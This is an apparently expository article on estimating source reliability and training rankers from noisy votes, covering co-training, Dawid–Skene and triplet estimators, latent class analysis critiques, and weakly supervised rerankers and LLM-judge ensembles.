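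In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on every vote separately. In their model, the labelers all apply the same linear rule with random errors. Training on separate votes gives calibrated probabilities, and the variance of the estimated rule is inversely proportional to the number of labelers. With majority votes, the variance is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number, and the scores become too extreme. But if the assumed error model is wrong, additional labelers stop improving training on separate votes, while training on majority votes keeps improving at the slower rate. An engineer who only wants a ranking and doesn't trust the error model has a good reason to use majority votes.

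### How many votes it takes

Averaging out the source's errors takes extra data. Suppose we want to tell candidates with mixed evidence (η = 0.5) from those with weak evidence (η = 0.2), and we count them as distinguishable if the difference in their average labels is twice its standard error. This takes about 18 candidates of each kind with gold labels, and about 87 with votes from a source with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3. If f is 0.6, so that the source supports most wrong candidates too, it takes about 490.

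The votes shrink a difference in η by the factor s − f, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/(s − f)². If the gap between s and f halves, the engineer needs about four times as many votes.

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* bounds the excess ranking error on clean labels by twice the estimation error on noisy labels, divided by a gap. The gap is the difference between the share of correct items among those labeled positive and the share among those labeled negative. If the proportions of positive labels and correct items are fixed, the gap is proportional to s − f. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting the factor of 1/gap again takes 1/gap²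 times as many labels.

This rule of thumb can be used to compare sources before training. A thousand votes with a gap of 0.5 are worth about 250 gold labels, and 5,000 votes with a gap of 0.2 are worth about 200. Van Rooyen and Williamson develop a general theory of learning from corrupted data, partly to inform decisions about which data to acquire. The rule applies only if the errors are conditionally independent. If they aren't, more votes make the model more confident in the shared mistakes.

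### Measuring the ranking against the votes

Without gold labels, an engineer can only test the reranker on more votes from the held-out source. The measured AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported candidate scores above a randomly chosen refuted one. It is usually lower than the true AUC because some supported candidates are wrong and some refuted ones are correct.

Let a be the share of supported candidates that are wrong, and b the share of refuted candidates that are correct. Menon and colleagues showed in 2015 that

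measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

To see why, take a = b = 0.2 and a true AUC of 0.90. A supported and a refuted candidate can form four kinds of pairs:

| Supported candidate | Refuted candidate | Share of pairs | Probability that the supported one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.50 |
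| Wrong | Correct | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 0.74. The same calculation with variables instead of numbers gives the formula. The two values of 0.50 follow from conditional independence. Among correct candidates, the ones the source happened to support have no better visible evidence than the ones it refuted, so the model can't distinguish them.

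Even a perfect reranker would reach an AUC of only 0.80 on these votes, so a measured AUC of 0.74 may come from a very good one. A result clearly above 0.80 would be a bad sign, because it would mean that the model can predict some of the source's mistakes, either through leakage or through shared errors. This ceiling is useful only with estimates of a and b.

Two rerankers tested on the same votes keep their order, but the difference between their AUCs shrinks. True AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.74 and 0.71. Results on different sets of candidates can't be compared without a correction, because a and b depend on how many candidates are correct. With the source that has s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a reranker whose true AUC is 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.70 if half of the candidates are correct. If only a tenth are correct, most of the supported candidates are wrong, and its measured AUC is 0.58.

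Menon and colleagues show that balanced error, the average of the error rates on correct and on wrong candidates, has the same property. They also give strong evidence that these two are essentially the only common measures one can optimize on noisy labels without knowing anything about the noise. If s and f are constant, though, a reranker's top choice is also easy to assess, because the source supports it in a share of queries equal to f + (s − f) times the share in which it is correct. Li and Zhu's reranker picked a correct solution for 56.8% of problems, so a source with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3 would support its choice for about 58%. A perfect reranker would pick a correct solution from the same candidates for 87.1% of problems, and the source would support its choice for about 74%.

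### Error rates that differ between queries

The source's error rates can differ between queries. For example, drug trials may be reliable for heart disease but unreliable for depression. Within one disease, the formula still holds with that disease's own s and f, so q still rises with η and the order is correct. But the model's input must identify which disease each candidate belongs to.

Scores can be misleading when compared across diseases. Suppose that s = 0.9 and f = 0.5 for one disease, and s = 0.6 and f = 0.1 for another. A candidate for the first disease with only a 20% chance of being correct scores 0.58, while a candidate for the second with an 80% chance scores 0.50. This matters to a company looking for the best project overall, but not to one looking for the best treatment for each disease. It is another reason to convert scores to ranks within each query before averaging them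 across models.

Each query also needs its own check that s is greater than f. A reranker trained on Bird's *ERBB2* predictions, for example, would tend to order the stomach cancer list correctly and the breast cancer list backwards. Error rates that differ between candidates within a query are harder to handle, because they can change the order of the candidates.

### Co-training

The idea of labeling one kind of evidence with another is almost three decades old. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to recognize the home pages of university courses. They treat the words on a page and the words in links that point to it as two kinds of evidence, or "views". They assume that either view is enough to classify the page correctly, and that the two are conditionally independent given the correct class.

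Their main theorem starts with a weak predictor based on one view, such as whether the word "handouts" appears on the page. Its output provides noisy labels for training a model on the other view. Because the views are conditionally independent, the errors in these labels are random with respect to the second view, so the predictor serves as the held-out source. Under the theorem, unlabeled pages are then enough to learn an accurate classifier, as long as an algorithm can learn that kind of rule from randomly flipped labels.

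The first predictor can be very weak. In their data, 22% of the pages were course home pages. Suppose that "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and that 60% of those are course home pages. The word then appears on 27% of course home pages (s = 0.27) and 5% of other pages (f = 0.05). It misses most course home pages, but s is still greater than f.

The ranking result at the start of this section needs only the second assumption. It holds for any η between 0 and 1, so the visible evidence doesn't have to determine whether a candidate is correct. When it doesn't, the model can only rank candidates by how likely they are to be correct.

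The algorithm that Blum and Mitchell tested is different from the procedure in the theorem. It starts with 12 labeled pages, 3 of them course home pages, and trains one classifier on each view. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labels the one page that it is most confident is a course home page and the three that it is most confident are not. These pages go into a shared training set, and both classifiers train again. Blum and Mitchell used 1,051 pages from four computer science departments and held out a quarter for testing, with these average error rates over five random splits:

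| Classifier | 12 labeled pages only | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Labeling every page "not a course home page" gives an error rate of 22%. The improvement is large, but it comes from one dataset, and the link-based classifier barely improved. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words for an accurate classifier, which would also violate their first assumption.

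They also doubted the second assumption, which seems plausible at first because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. They remark that the theorem can be read as showing why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all". If it held exactly, a slight hint and many unlabeled pages would be enough to learn the classification, and few real problems are that easy.

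Platanios (2018), in *Agreement-based Learning*, points out that in co-training, a confidently wrong model adds its errors to the shared training set, where the other models learn from them. Training on held-out evidence avoids this problem because the outside source's votes don't change during training, so the reranker can't corrupt its own labels. But the 12 labeled pages in co-training show which class is which, and training on held-out evidence has to get that information from somewhere else.

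### Bounding error by disagreement

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, observed that the 1998 theorem has no apparent connection to the algorithm Blum and Mitchell ran and doesn't bound the error in terms of anything measurable. They proved a bound in measurable terms for two classification rules, each of which uses a different view and may abstain. The bound again assumes that the views are conditionally independent given the truth.

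In the terms used here, let d be the share of candidates that rule 1 refutes among those that rule 2 supports, leaving out the ones on which rule 1 abstains. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the probability that rule 1 refutes a correct candidate is at most

d / (1 − 2d)

The denominator is the agreement rate, 1 − d, minus the disagreement rate, d. If the rules disagree on 5% of these candidates, rule 1 is wrong on at most 5.6% of correct candidates. The limit rises to 12.5% at 10% disagreement and 33% at 20%. The same calculation for the candidates that rule 2 refutes gives a limit on how often rule 1 supports a wrong candidate.

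The proof starts with the candidates that rule 2 supports, of which a share c is correct. Since the views are conditionally independent, rule 1 refutes these correct candidates at its usual error rate, e. This alone produces a disagreement rate of c × e, which can't exceed the overall disagreement rate d, so e is at most d/c. Dasgupta and colleagues then show that c is at least 1 − 2d.

The bound requires the rules to agree more often than they disagree, both among the candidates that rule 2 supports and among those it refutes. This rules out the earlier case in which two cautious sources agree mostly because both refute nearly everything. But the bound is useless for weak sources. If two sources have s = 0.8, f = 0.3 and independent errors, and half of the candidates are correct, one source refutes 34% of the candidates that the other supports, and the formula gives a limit above 100%. A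 reranker can still learn the correct order from either source. A ranking needs only a small difference between s and f because it averages over many votes, whereas the bound certifies individual answers.

Reversing both rules leaves their agreement unchanged, so the bound shows that they separate correct candidates from wrong ones, but not which group is correct. A few gold labels are enough to identify the correct group. The allowance for sampling error also grows with the complexity of the rules and would be enormous for a modern neural network, but measuring disagreement on fresh candidates after training avoids this. The assumption of conditional independence is harder to avoid. Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as "at best only approximately true in practice" and suggest, as future work, a version of the bound that tolerates a small amount of dependence.

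### What the votes cannot teach

Even with perfect conditional independence and unlimited votes, the model can't learn a distinction that doesn't affect how often the held-out source supports a claim. Suppose two claims linking genes to a disease are both true, but one gene has a large effect and the other a tiny one. A source that responds only to whether a claim is true supports both at the same rate. Training on that source therefore doesn't teach the model to rank the gene with the large effect higher, although a drug developer would prefer it.

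A source can also fail to distinguish true claims from false ones for some kinds of candidates. Suppose the held-out source is an experiment on liver cells, and some of the candidate genes affect the disease only through the immune system. The experiment may refute nearly all claims about those genes, true or false, so s equals f for these claims and both are low. The model learns to give these claims the same low score, and ranks a true claim about the immune system below a doubtful one about the liver. More votes from the same experiment would only reinforce the low scores.

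The input also limits the reranker, because candidates with the same visible evidence get the same score, even if one is correct and the other is not. In the example with three kinds of evidence, the best possible AUC is 0.81, even with gold labels. Raising it would require more evidence about each candidate.

Agreement between models trained on the same kind of input does not reveal this limit. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows that disagreement between independently trained models tracks how much worse they are than the best possible model, not their total error. In one of its examples, the label differs at random from what the input suggests in 15% of cases. Two models that have learned the best possible rule agree on every input, and both are wrong 15% of the time. The disagreement bound doesn't apply to them because they use the same view.

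Withholding a source tightens this limit because the input then lacks any information found only in that source. For example, a model that predicts human trial results from genetics, cell experiments and text cannot predict a drug side effect that shows up only in those trials.

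## Estimating the reliability of sources from their agreement

Turning a reranker's scores into probabilities of correctness requires the held-out source's rates, s and f, and the ranking is right only if s is greater than f. One source's votes can't establish the rates or which is greater. With three or more sources whose errors are unrelated, an engineer can estimate each source's rates from how often the sources agree, without gold labels. Such sources have only the truth in common, so any agreement beyond chance must come from it. Peer ranking, the 2005 method for yeast proteins, used a version of this idea, which statisticians had worked out for clinical data a quarter of a century earlier.

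### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody has the true answers. The problem is circular. If we knew which candidates were correct, we could count each source's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out which candidates are probably correct. Their method alternates between the two:

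1. Guess each candidate's probability of being correct, for example as the share of sources that support it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional gold labels. A source's s is the total probability of the candidates it supports, divided by the total for all candidates. Its f is the same ratio, computed with the probabilities of being wrong. The average probability estimates the share of candidates that are correct.
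3. Update each candidate with Bayes' rule. Take the share of correct candidates and multiply it by s for each source that supports the candidate and by 1 − s for each that refutes it. Then take the share of wrong candidates and multiply by f and 1 − f in the same way. The new probability is the first product divided by the sum of both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of the candidates are correct and three sources all have s = 0.8 and f = 0.3. If two sources support a candidate and one refutes it, the products are 0.064 for a correct candidate and 0.0315 for an incorrect one, so the candidate has a 67% chance of being correct. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent given whether the candidate is correct.

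Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". But Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, caution that it is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves, and that a bad first guess can lead to a bad solution.

Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tried the method on ten classifiers that had each labeled 16,758 examples in a search-evaluation contest. The estimated scores correlated strongly with scores from expert judgments on three of four measures. But a cruder method usually did as well. It picks one classifier's label at random for each example, scores every classifier against the result, and averages over 1,000 repetitions. The correlation also can't show whether the estimates were too high overall, because adding ten points to every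 estimated accuracy would leave it unchanged. All ten classifiers combined crowd workers' judgments, so they may well have shared mistakes.

### Two tests in two populations

Two sources are normally too few to estimate how reliable each one is. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that comparing two fallible observers gives their agreement rate but not their individual error rates, which can be estimated with three independent observers.

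*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the rates with only two tests by applying both in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible joint results, which give three free proportions per population and six in total. There are also six unknowns: s and f for each test, and the share of ill people in each population. The method works only if each test has the same rates in both populations and the tests' errors are independent.

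Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively.

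That is a good match, but it covers only missed cases. Hui and Walter suggest that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but they use two skin tests. A healthy person who reacts to one might well react to the other, and this can't be checked in patients who all have the disease.

### Data programming

In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues brought the idea into the training of machine learning models. The user writes labeling functions, which are short programs that each label some of the data and skip the rest. In their example, the functions decide whether a sentence claims that a gene causes a disease. One function looks the pair up in a database, another applies a rule of thumb to the text, and a third combines the two. A statistical model estimates each function's accuracy from the labels the functions assign,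 then computes the probability that each sentence makes such a claim. These probabilities are the training labels for a second model.

On text from genomics, drug research and news, this improved the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by an average of 2.34 points out of 100 over a simpler method that takes its labels from an existing database. *SALUS* (2026) applies the approach to find wrong answers in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries.

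Data programming uses every source to make the label, while training on held-out evidence keeps most of them in the input, so their guarantees require different assumptions. For data programming, Ratner and colleagues assume that the sources' votes already contain everything the input features could reveal about the true class. A held-out vote can contain much less information about the class, as long as its errors are unrelated to the input.

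### The triplet method

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen et al., 2020) replaced the repeated estimation with a formula that takes three sources at a time. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and each source is as accurate on correct candidates as on wrong ones. A source's vote v is +1 for support and −1 for refute, and Y is +1 for a correct candidate and −1 for a wrong one. The product v·Y is then +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average, a, equals twice the source's accuracy minus 1, so a perfect source scores 1 and a guessing source scores 0.

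Nobody can observe v·Y, because Y is unknown. But if we multiply the products for two sources, Y appears twice, and Y² is always 1:

(v₁·Y)(v₂·Y) = v₁·v₂

With independent errors, the average of the left side is a₁·a₂. The average of the right side, m₁₂, is the share of candidates on which the two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three sources therefore give three equations:

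m₁₂ = a₁·a₂, m₁₃ = a₁·a₃, m₂₃ = a₂·a₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(m₁₂·m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Take three sources that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their accuracy scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and an engineer who knows none of this observes the following:

| Pair of sources | Agreement rate | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
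| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. Exchanging the indices recovers 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two.

The simple version breaks down when sources lean toward one answer. Three useless sources that each support 80% of all candidates at random agree on 68% of them, so every m is 0.36, and the formula declares each source 80% accurate. Jaffe and colleagues use a form that avoids this by subtracting the product of the two average votes from m. If θ is the share of candidates that are correct, the result is the covariance

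m₁₂ − (average of v₁)(average of v₂) = 4θ(1 − θ)(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂)

The difference s − f is zero for useless sources. For better ones, the same division of three covariances gives s − f up to a factor common to all sources, which is enough to find the source whose votes make the best training target. Calculating s and f themselves requires θ, which Jaffe and colleagues estimate from how the votes of three sources vary together, again assuming independence.

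### Copying looks like reliability

Now suppose sources 2 and 3 both draw on one database, which is right about 81% of the time. Source 2 repeats the database's answer for 99% of candidates and source 3 for 83%. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, and they agree with source 1 as often as before. But they now make the same mistake on 16% of candidates instead of 6%, so they agree with each other on 82% of candidates instead of 62%, and m₂₃ rises from 0.24 to 0.64.

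| Source | Actual accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 83% |

The best source now appears to be the worst, and source 2 appears almost infallible. The extra agreement lowers the estimate for source 1, because m₂₃ is in the denominator of its formula, and raises the estimates for sources 2 and 3, because m₂₃ is in the numerator of theirs. Copying is therefore mistaken for reliability, and an independent source looks unreliable because it doesn't copy. The estimates equal the rates at which the three sources match the database, not the rates at which they are correct.

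Labels built from these estimates are right 80% of the time, while source 1's votes alone are right 90% of the time. The estimated weight of source 2 is so large that the combined vote always follows it, even when both other sources disagree with it. Bayes' rule with the estimated rates then gives source 2's answer an 88% chance of being right, but the actual chance is 28%. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the wrong estimates reproduce the frequency of every voting pattern exactly.

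This can easily happen without literal copying when language models are used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judgments from GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. If three judges are each 92% accurate and their errors correlate at that level, any two of them agree on about 94% of items. The triplet formula then estimates each judge's accuracy at about 97%, which misses more than half of their errors.

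### What the votes leave undetermined

Even if the sources are independent, we can't tell from the votes which candidates are correct. If we swap the labels "correct" and "wrong" on every candidate, and swap s and f for each source, the votes stay the same. In the triplet formula, this ambiguity is the choice between the positive and negative square root.

Hui and Walter's tuberculosis data have such a mirror-image solution. In it, 97% of the people in the school district have tuberculosis, and the Mantoux test misses 99% of cases while giving a positive result for 97% of healthy people. This is implausible on common-sense grounds, but it has the same likelihood as the solution it mirrors. For scientific claims that nobody has tested, there may be no common-sense grounds for choosing between the two solutions.

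Methods therefore assume the answer. Jaffe and colleagues require more than half of the sources to be better than chance. *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data* (Sala, Varma and colleagues, 2019) requires connected sources to be better than chance on average. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the Dawid–Skene model to language model judges, chooses the version of the fitted model that agrees better with the majority vote. These defaults are sensible but assume that most sources aren't misled in the same direction.

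It is harder to know whether the common factor behind the votes is truth at all. Suppose the engineer in the database example adds a fourth source, which is right 75% of the time and doesn't use the database. Two accounts of the four sources now fit the votes equally well:

| Source | Accuracy if 2 and 3 share errors | Accuracy if 1 and 4 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 99.0% |
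| 3 | 70% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 75% | 65.3% |

Each of the 16 voting patterns has the same expected frequency under both accounts. In both, sources 1 and 4 follow one hidden variable and sources 2 and 3 follow another. One variable is the truth and the other is the database, but we can't tell from the votes which is which. Adding more sources outside the database would make the first account more plausible, because under the second they would all have to share errors, but it wouldn't rule out the second.

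A survey of university graduates shows the same thing with real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) reports a study by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau in which 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about low or failing grades. The researchers used only the answers to estimate how often each question missed a graduate with such a grade, then checked those estimates against the registrar's records.

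| Question | Missed, estimated from agreement | Missed, according to records |
|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

Graduates who hid or had forgotten a bad grade presumably gave the same wrong answer each time, so the method treated their answers as correct. The hidden variable it found is closer to whether a graduate admits to a low grade than to whether they received one.

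Spencer also discusses an application of the Hui–Walter method to verdicts by judges and juries in 411 burglary and car theft trials. Judge and jury hear the same evidence, so if it is misleading, both may convict an innocent person, and the model will tend to count that person as guilty. If a correct verdict is instead defined as one that follows the evidence, the estimated error rate is a poor guide to how many innocent people go to prison.

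### Criticism from medical statistics

Medical researchers call these methods latent class analysis because they sort patients into unobserved classes. Researchers use them to evaluate new diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists, though some statisticians oppose this use.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for three tests that show how the estimates depend on the observed associations. Any association between two tests counts as evidence that both are accurate. They then applied the method to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition was known, so they could compare the estimates with the facts:

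| Test | s, actual | s, estimated | f, actual | f, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three tests are poor, but the method makes them look good. For test 1, the gap between s and f is 0.26, but the method estimates it as 0.71. Because the value of a vote grows with the square of this gap, an engineer relying on the estimate would value these votes at about seven times their true value.

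The probabilities for individual subjects were also far too extreme. For the 207 subjects with three positive results, the model gave a 99% probability of impaired hearing, but only 63% of them had it. For the 162 with three negative results, it gave less than 1%, but 23% had it. The model was much better at ranking the patterns of results, putting 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order. How much shared errors damage a ranking seems to depend on how they are distributed among the sources. Here they inflated the estimated reliability of all three tests by similar amounts, while in the database example they affected only two sources and gave the wrong one the most influence.

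Spencer gives a general reason for such optimism, extending a 1988 result by John Uebersax. If each source identifies the hidden class at least as well as chance, and the truth doesn't help predict the votes once the hidden class is known, then every source's real error rates are at least as high as the estimated ones. Source 2 in the database example fits this pattern, since its apparent accuracy is 99% and its real accuracy is 80%. Source 1 doesn't meet the second condition, because it still follows the truth when the database is wrong, and the method underrates it. The estimates therefore aren't a safe upper limit on accuracy when some sources are independent.

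With three tests, the data can't be used to check the assumption of independence, because there are seven free proportions and the model has seven unknowns. Pepe and Janes advise strongly against using the method in this case. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), says that anyone using it should justify their assumptions from a clear definition of the disease and from biological knowledge of how the tests work.

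More tests don't remove the difficulty. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined models in which tests can share errors in different ways. The estimated error rates depended on which form of sharing the analyst assumed, and it was nearly impossible to tell from the data which form was right. The four-source example above is a small case of this. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, their follow-up paper found that this assumption hardly matters once a small percentage of cases have a gold-standard result.

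### Modeling the dependence

Defenders of the approach reply that the model should include the sources' shared errors. The simplest way is to add two terms for each pair of sources that may err together, one for correct candidates and one for wrong ones. Four sources supply 15 free proportions and the independent model uses nine, which leaves room for at most six extra terms, but four sources form six pairs, which would need twelve. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) had this problem with veterinary tests in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, where the extra terms left too little information for a unique estimate.

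The analyst therefore has to know in advance which sources are linked. Data programming lets the user supply a graph of the links, and Fu and colleagues build triplets only from unlinked sources. One linked pair means that the analyst needs one additional independent source. In the database example, an engineer who knows that sources 2 and 3 are linked can use sources 1, 2 and 4 as one triplet and sources 1, 3 and 4 as another. Both give source 1 its correct score of 0.8.

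The number of separate groups matters more than the number of sources. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluates four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the model lets their errors correlate, and it does the same for the other two. Two linked pairs amount to only two independent sources, which generally isn't enough to determine error rates in one population, so the results must also depend on the priors. In the drug example, if the published text relies on the cell experiments, the four sources form three groups (genetics, trials, and cell experiments together with published text), which is the minimum for determining error rates in one population.

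Allowing for dependence between sources seems to reduce precision only slightly, even if the dependence doesn't exist. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that including dependence terms for diseased people reduced precision minimally, while omitting them caused bias when the tests were dependent. It also found that latent class analysis that wrongly assumes independence is still much better than the common alternative of treating one imperfect test as the truth.

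*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn the shared errors of language model judges from their scores. It models each score as a mixture of the answer's quality and other influences the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the judges. But the program has to decide which shared factor is quality. By default it chooses the strongest, which is wrong whenever a shared bias affects the scores more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

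Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if we assume nothing about shared errors, the judges' votes don't limit the share of candidates that are correct. Any share from 0% to 100% is consistent with the votes, because the votes might be unrelated to the truth. This is still the case if we assume that judges support correct candidates at least as often as wrong ones, since they could support both equally often.

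Outside knowledge of a judge's accuracy narrows the possible range for the share of correct candidates. If a judge supports 40% of candidates, and is known to support at least 80% of correct ones and refute at least 70% of wrong ones, then between 14% and 50% of the candidates are correct. These bounds hold whether or not the judge's errors are correlated with those of other judges.

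## Experiments with rankers and verifiers trained without correctness labels

An experiment with known answers can show whether sources are independent enough to learn from, which votes alone can't. Several groups have ranked candidates without correctness labels and then checked the results against known answers. None of these experiments fully tests the method, because none trains a reranker on a withheld source whose errors are unrelated to the reranker's input. In most of them, the labels come from the same text that the reranker reads, or from repeated judgments by one language model. PoPS, the gene-ranking method, is closer to the design needed for a full test, but the experiments with language models have much better answer keys.

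### Learning from a search formula

In *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to rank documents without human relevance judgments. They took their labels from BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. The queries came from a log of AOL searches, according to *Content-Based Weak Supervision for Ad-Hoc Re-Ranking* (2017).

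The networks did better than the formula used to train them. Mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top, rose by over 13% on a collection of news articles and over 35% on a collection of web pages. Training used no relevance judgments, but the choice of loss probably did, since Dehghani and colleagues tried several losses and kept the one that worked best.

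They credit the huge amount of training data and two design choices. The network learned to predict which of two documents BM25 ranks higher rather than predict its scores, and it learned its own representation of the text. A network that receives the same word statistics as BM25 can just learn BM25's formula.

The proof that a reranker can learn correctness from noisy votes doesn't explain this success. BM25's vote is a fixed function of the query and the document, so the network's input completely determines BM25's errors. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would reproduce BM25 exactly, including its failure to match "car" with "automobile". The real networks probably did better because they copied BM25 imperfectly. A network that represents related words similarly will tend to give similar scores to documents that use them, which corrects some of BM25's mistakes.

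Zamani and Croft later developed a theory of such training, summarized in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Weak Supervision for Information Retrieval* (2018). They treat the formula's labels as true labels with added noise, and prove that uniform noise does no harm if the ranking loss is symmetric. The hinge loss that Dehghani and colleagues chose is symmetric as long as the gap between two scores stays within its margin. But the noise in BM25's labels isn't uniform, because the formula fails mainly when a relevant document uses different words from the query. For non-uniform noise, Zamani and Croft prove only an upper bound on the loss. They also calculate how many independent labelers are needed for a given error rate, but several formulas that all count matching words would not be independent.

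In *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) used data programming to combine unsupervised ranking formulas and measures of similarity in meaning into training labels, then trained a BERT-based ranker on them. Without gold training labels, the ranker beat BM25 by a large margin on three datasets, and on two of them it also beat the best earlier fully supervised results. *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* (2023) describes a version with several rounds, in which each trained ranker labels the data for the next. The extra rounds add no outside evidence, so they cannot reliably correct mistakes that the first labeler passed on.

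More recent work uses language models in place of the formula. Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025), in *zELO*, used a group of language models to judge which of two documents was more relevant to a query. They converted these comparisons into one score per document, much as chess ratings are computed from games, and trained small rerankers on more than 5 million scores. They report gains of up to 5 points on a standard ranking score over commercial rerankers twice the size. A later stage of the process does use gold labels, in the form of human annotations.

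Pipitone and colleagues collect comparisons until a document's score settles, and they take this as a strong sign of its true relevance. But a score would settle just as well on a preference that all the models share. Their argument that human labels are weak is better. Rerankers usually learn from one document that a person marked as relevant and others that nobody marked. When Pipitone and colleagues used stronger models to find difficult unmarked documents, the trained reranker got worse, because many of those documents were more relevant than the marked one.

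### Programs and generated tests

*CodeT* (2022) uses agreement to rank computer programs. A language model writes many programs for the same task and, separately, many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group ranks higher if it contains more programs and passes more tests. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, CodeT raised the share of problems solved by the model code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

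This method ranks programs without using gold labels or training a reranker. The tests are not independent evidence, because the same model wrote both the tests and the programs and may have misread the task in the same way both times. Running the code still adds evidence, because a slip in a program is unlikely to match a slip in a test. It therefore exposes careless mistakes much better than misunderstandings.

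### Combining 33 verifiers

Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, chooses among a language model's answers by combining 33 verifiers with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are language models prompted to judge answers, and others are reward models, which produce a numerical score. Their success rates differ by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weaver converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the worst verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often pairs of them agree. Like data programming, it assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent.

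With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver's choices were correct 87.7% of the time on average, about 14.5 percentage points more often than the model's first answer. Weaver uses gold labels from 1% of the test questions to estimate overall statistics, such as the share of answers that are correct. This is a good use for so few labels, because fitting the verifiers' weights directly to 1% of the labels gave accuracy 20.1% lower on average than fitting them to all the labels. More human judgment probably entered earlier, since developers often train reward models on people's preferences.

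The researchers then trained a reranker with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and the answer. The reranker is much smaller than the models whose scores Weaver combines, but it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy. It also cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

This doesn't show that the small reranker averaged out the verifiers' errors. The verifiers are given the same questions and answers as the reranker, so it can learn their shared mistakes as easily as their correct judgments. In the experiments with randomly flipped labels, a small network ranked much better than its labels did, while this reranker ranked slightly worse than its teachers. The reranker's size may explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence that it learned their errors.

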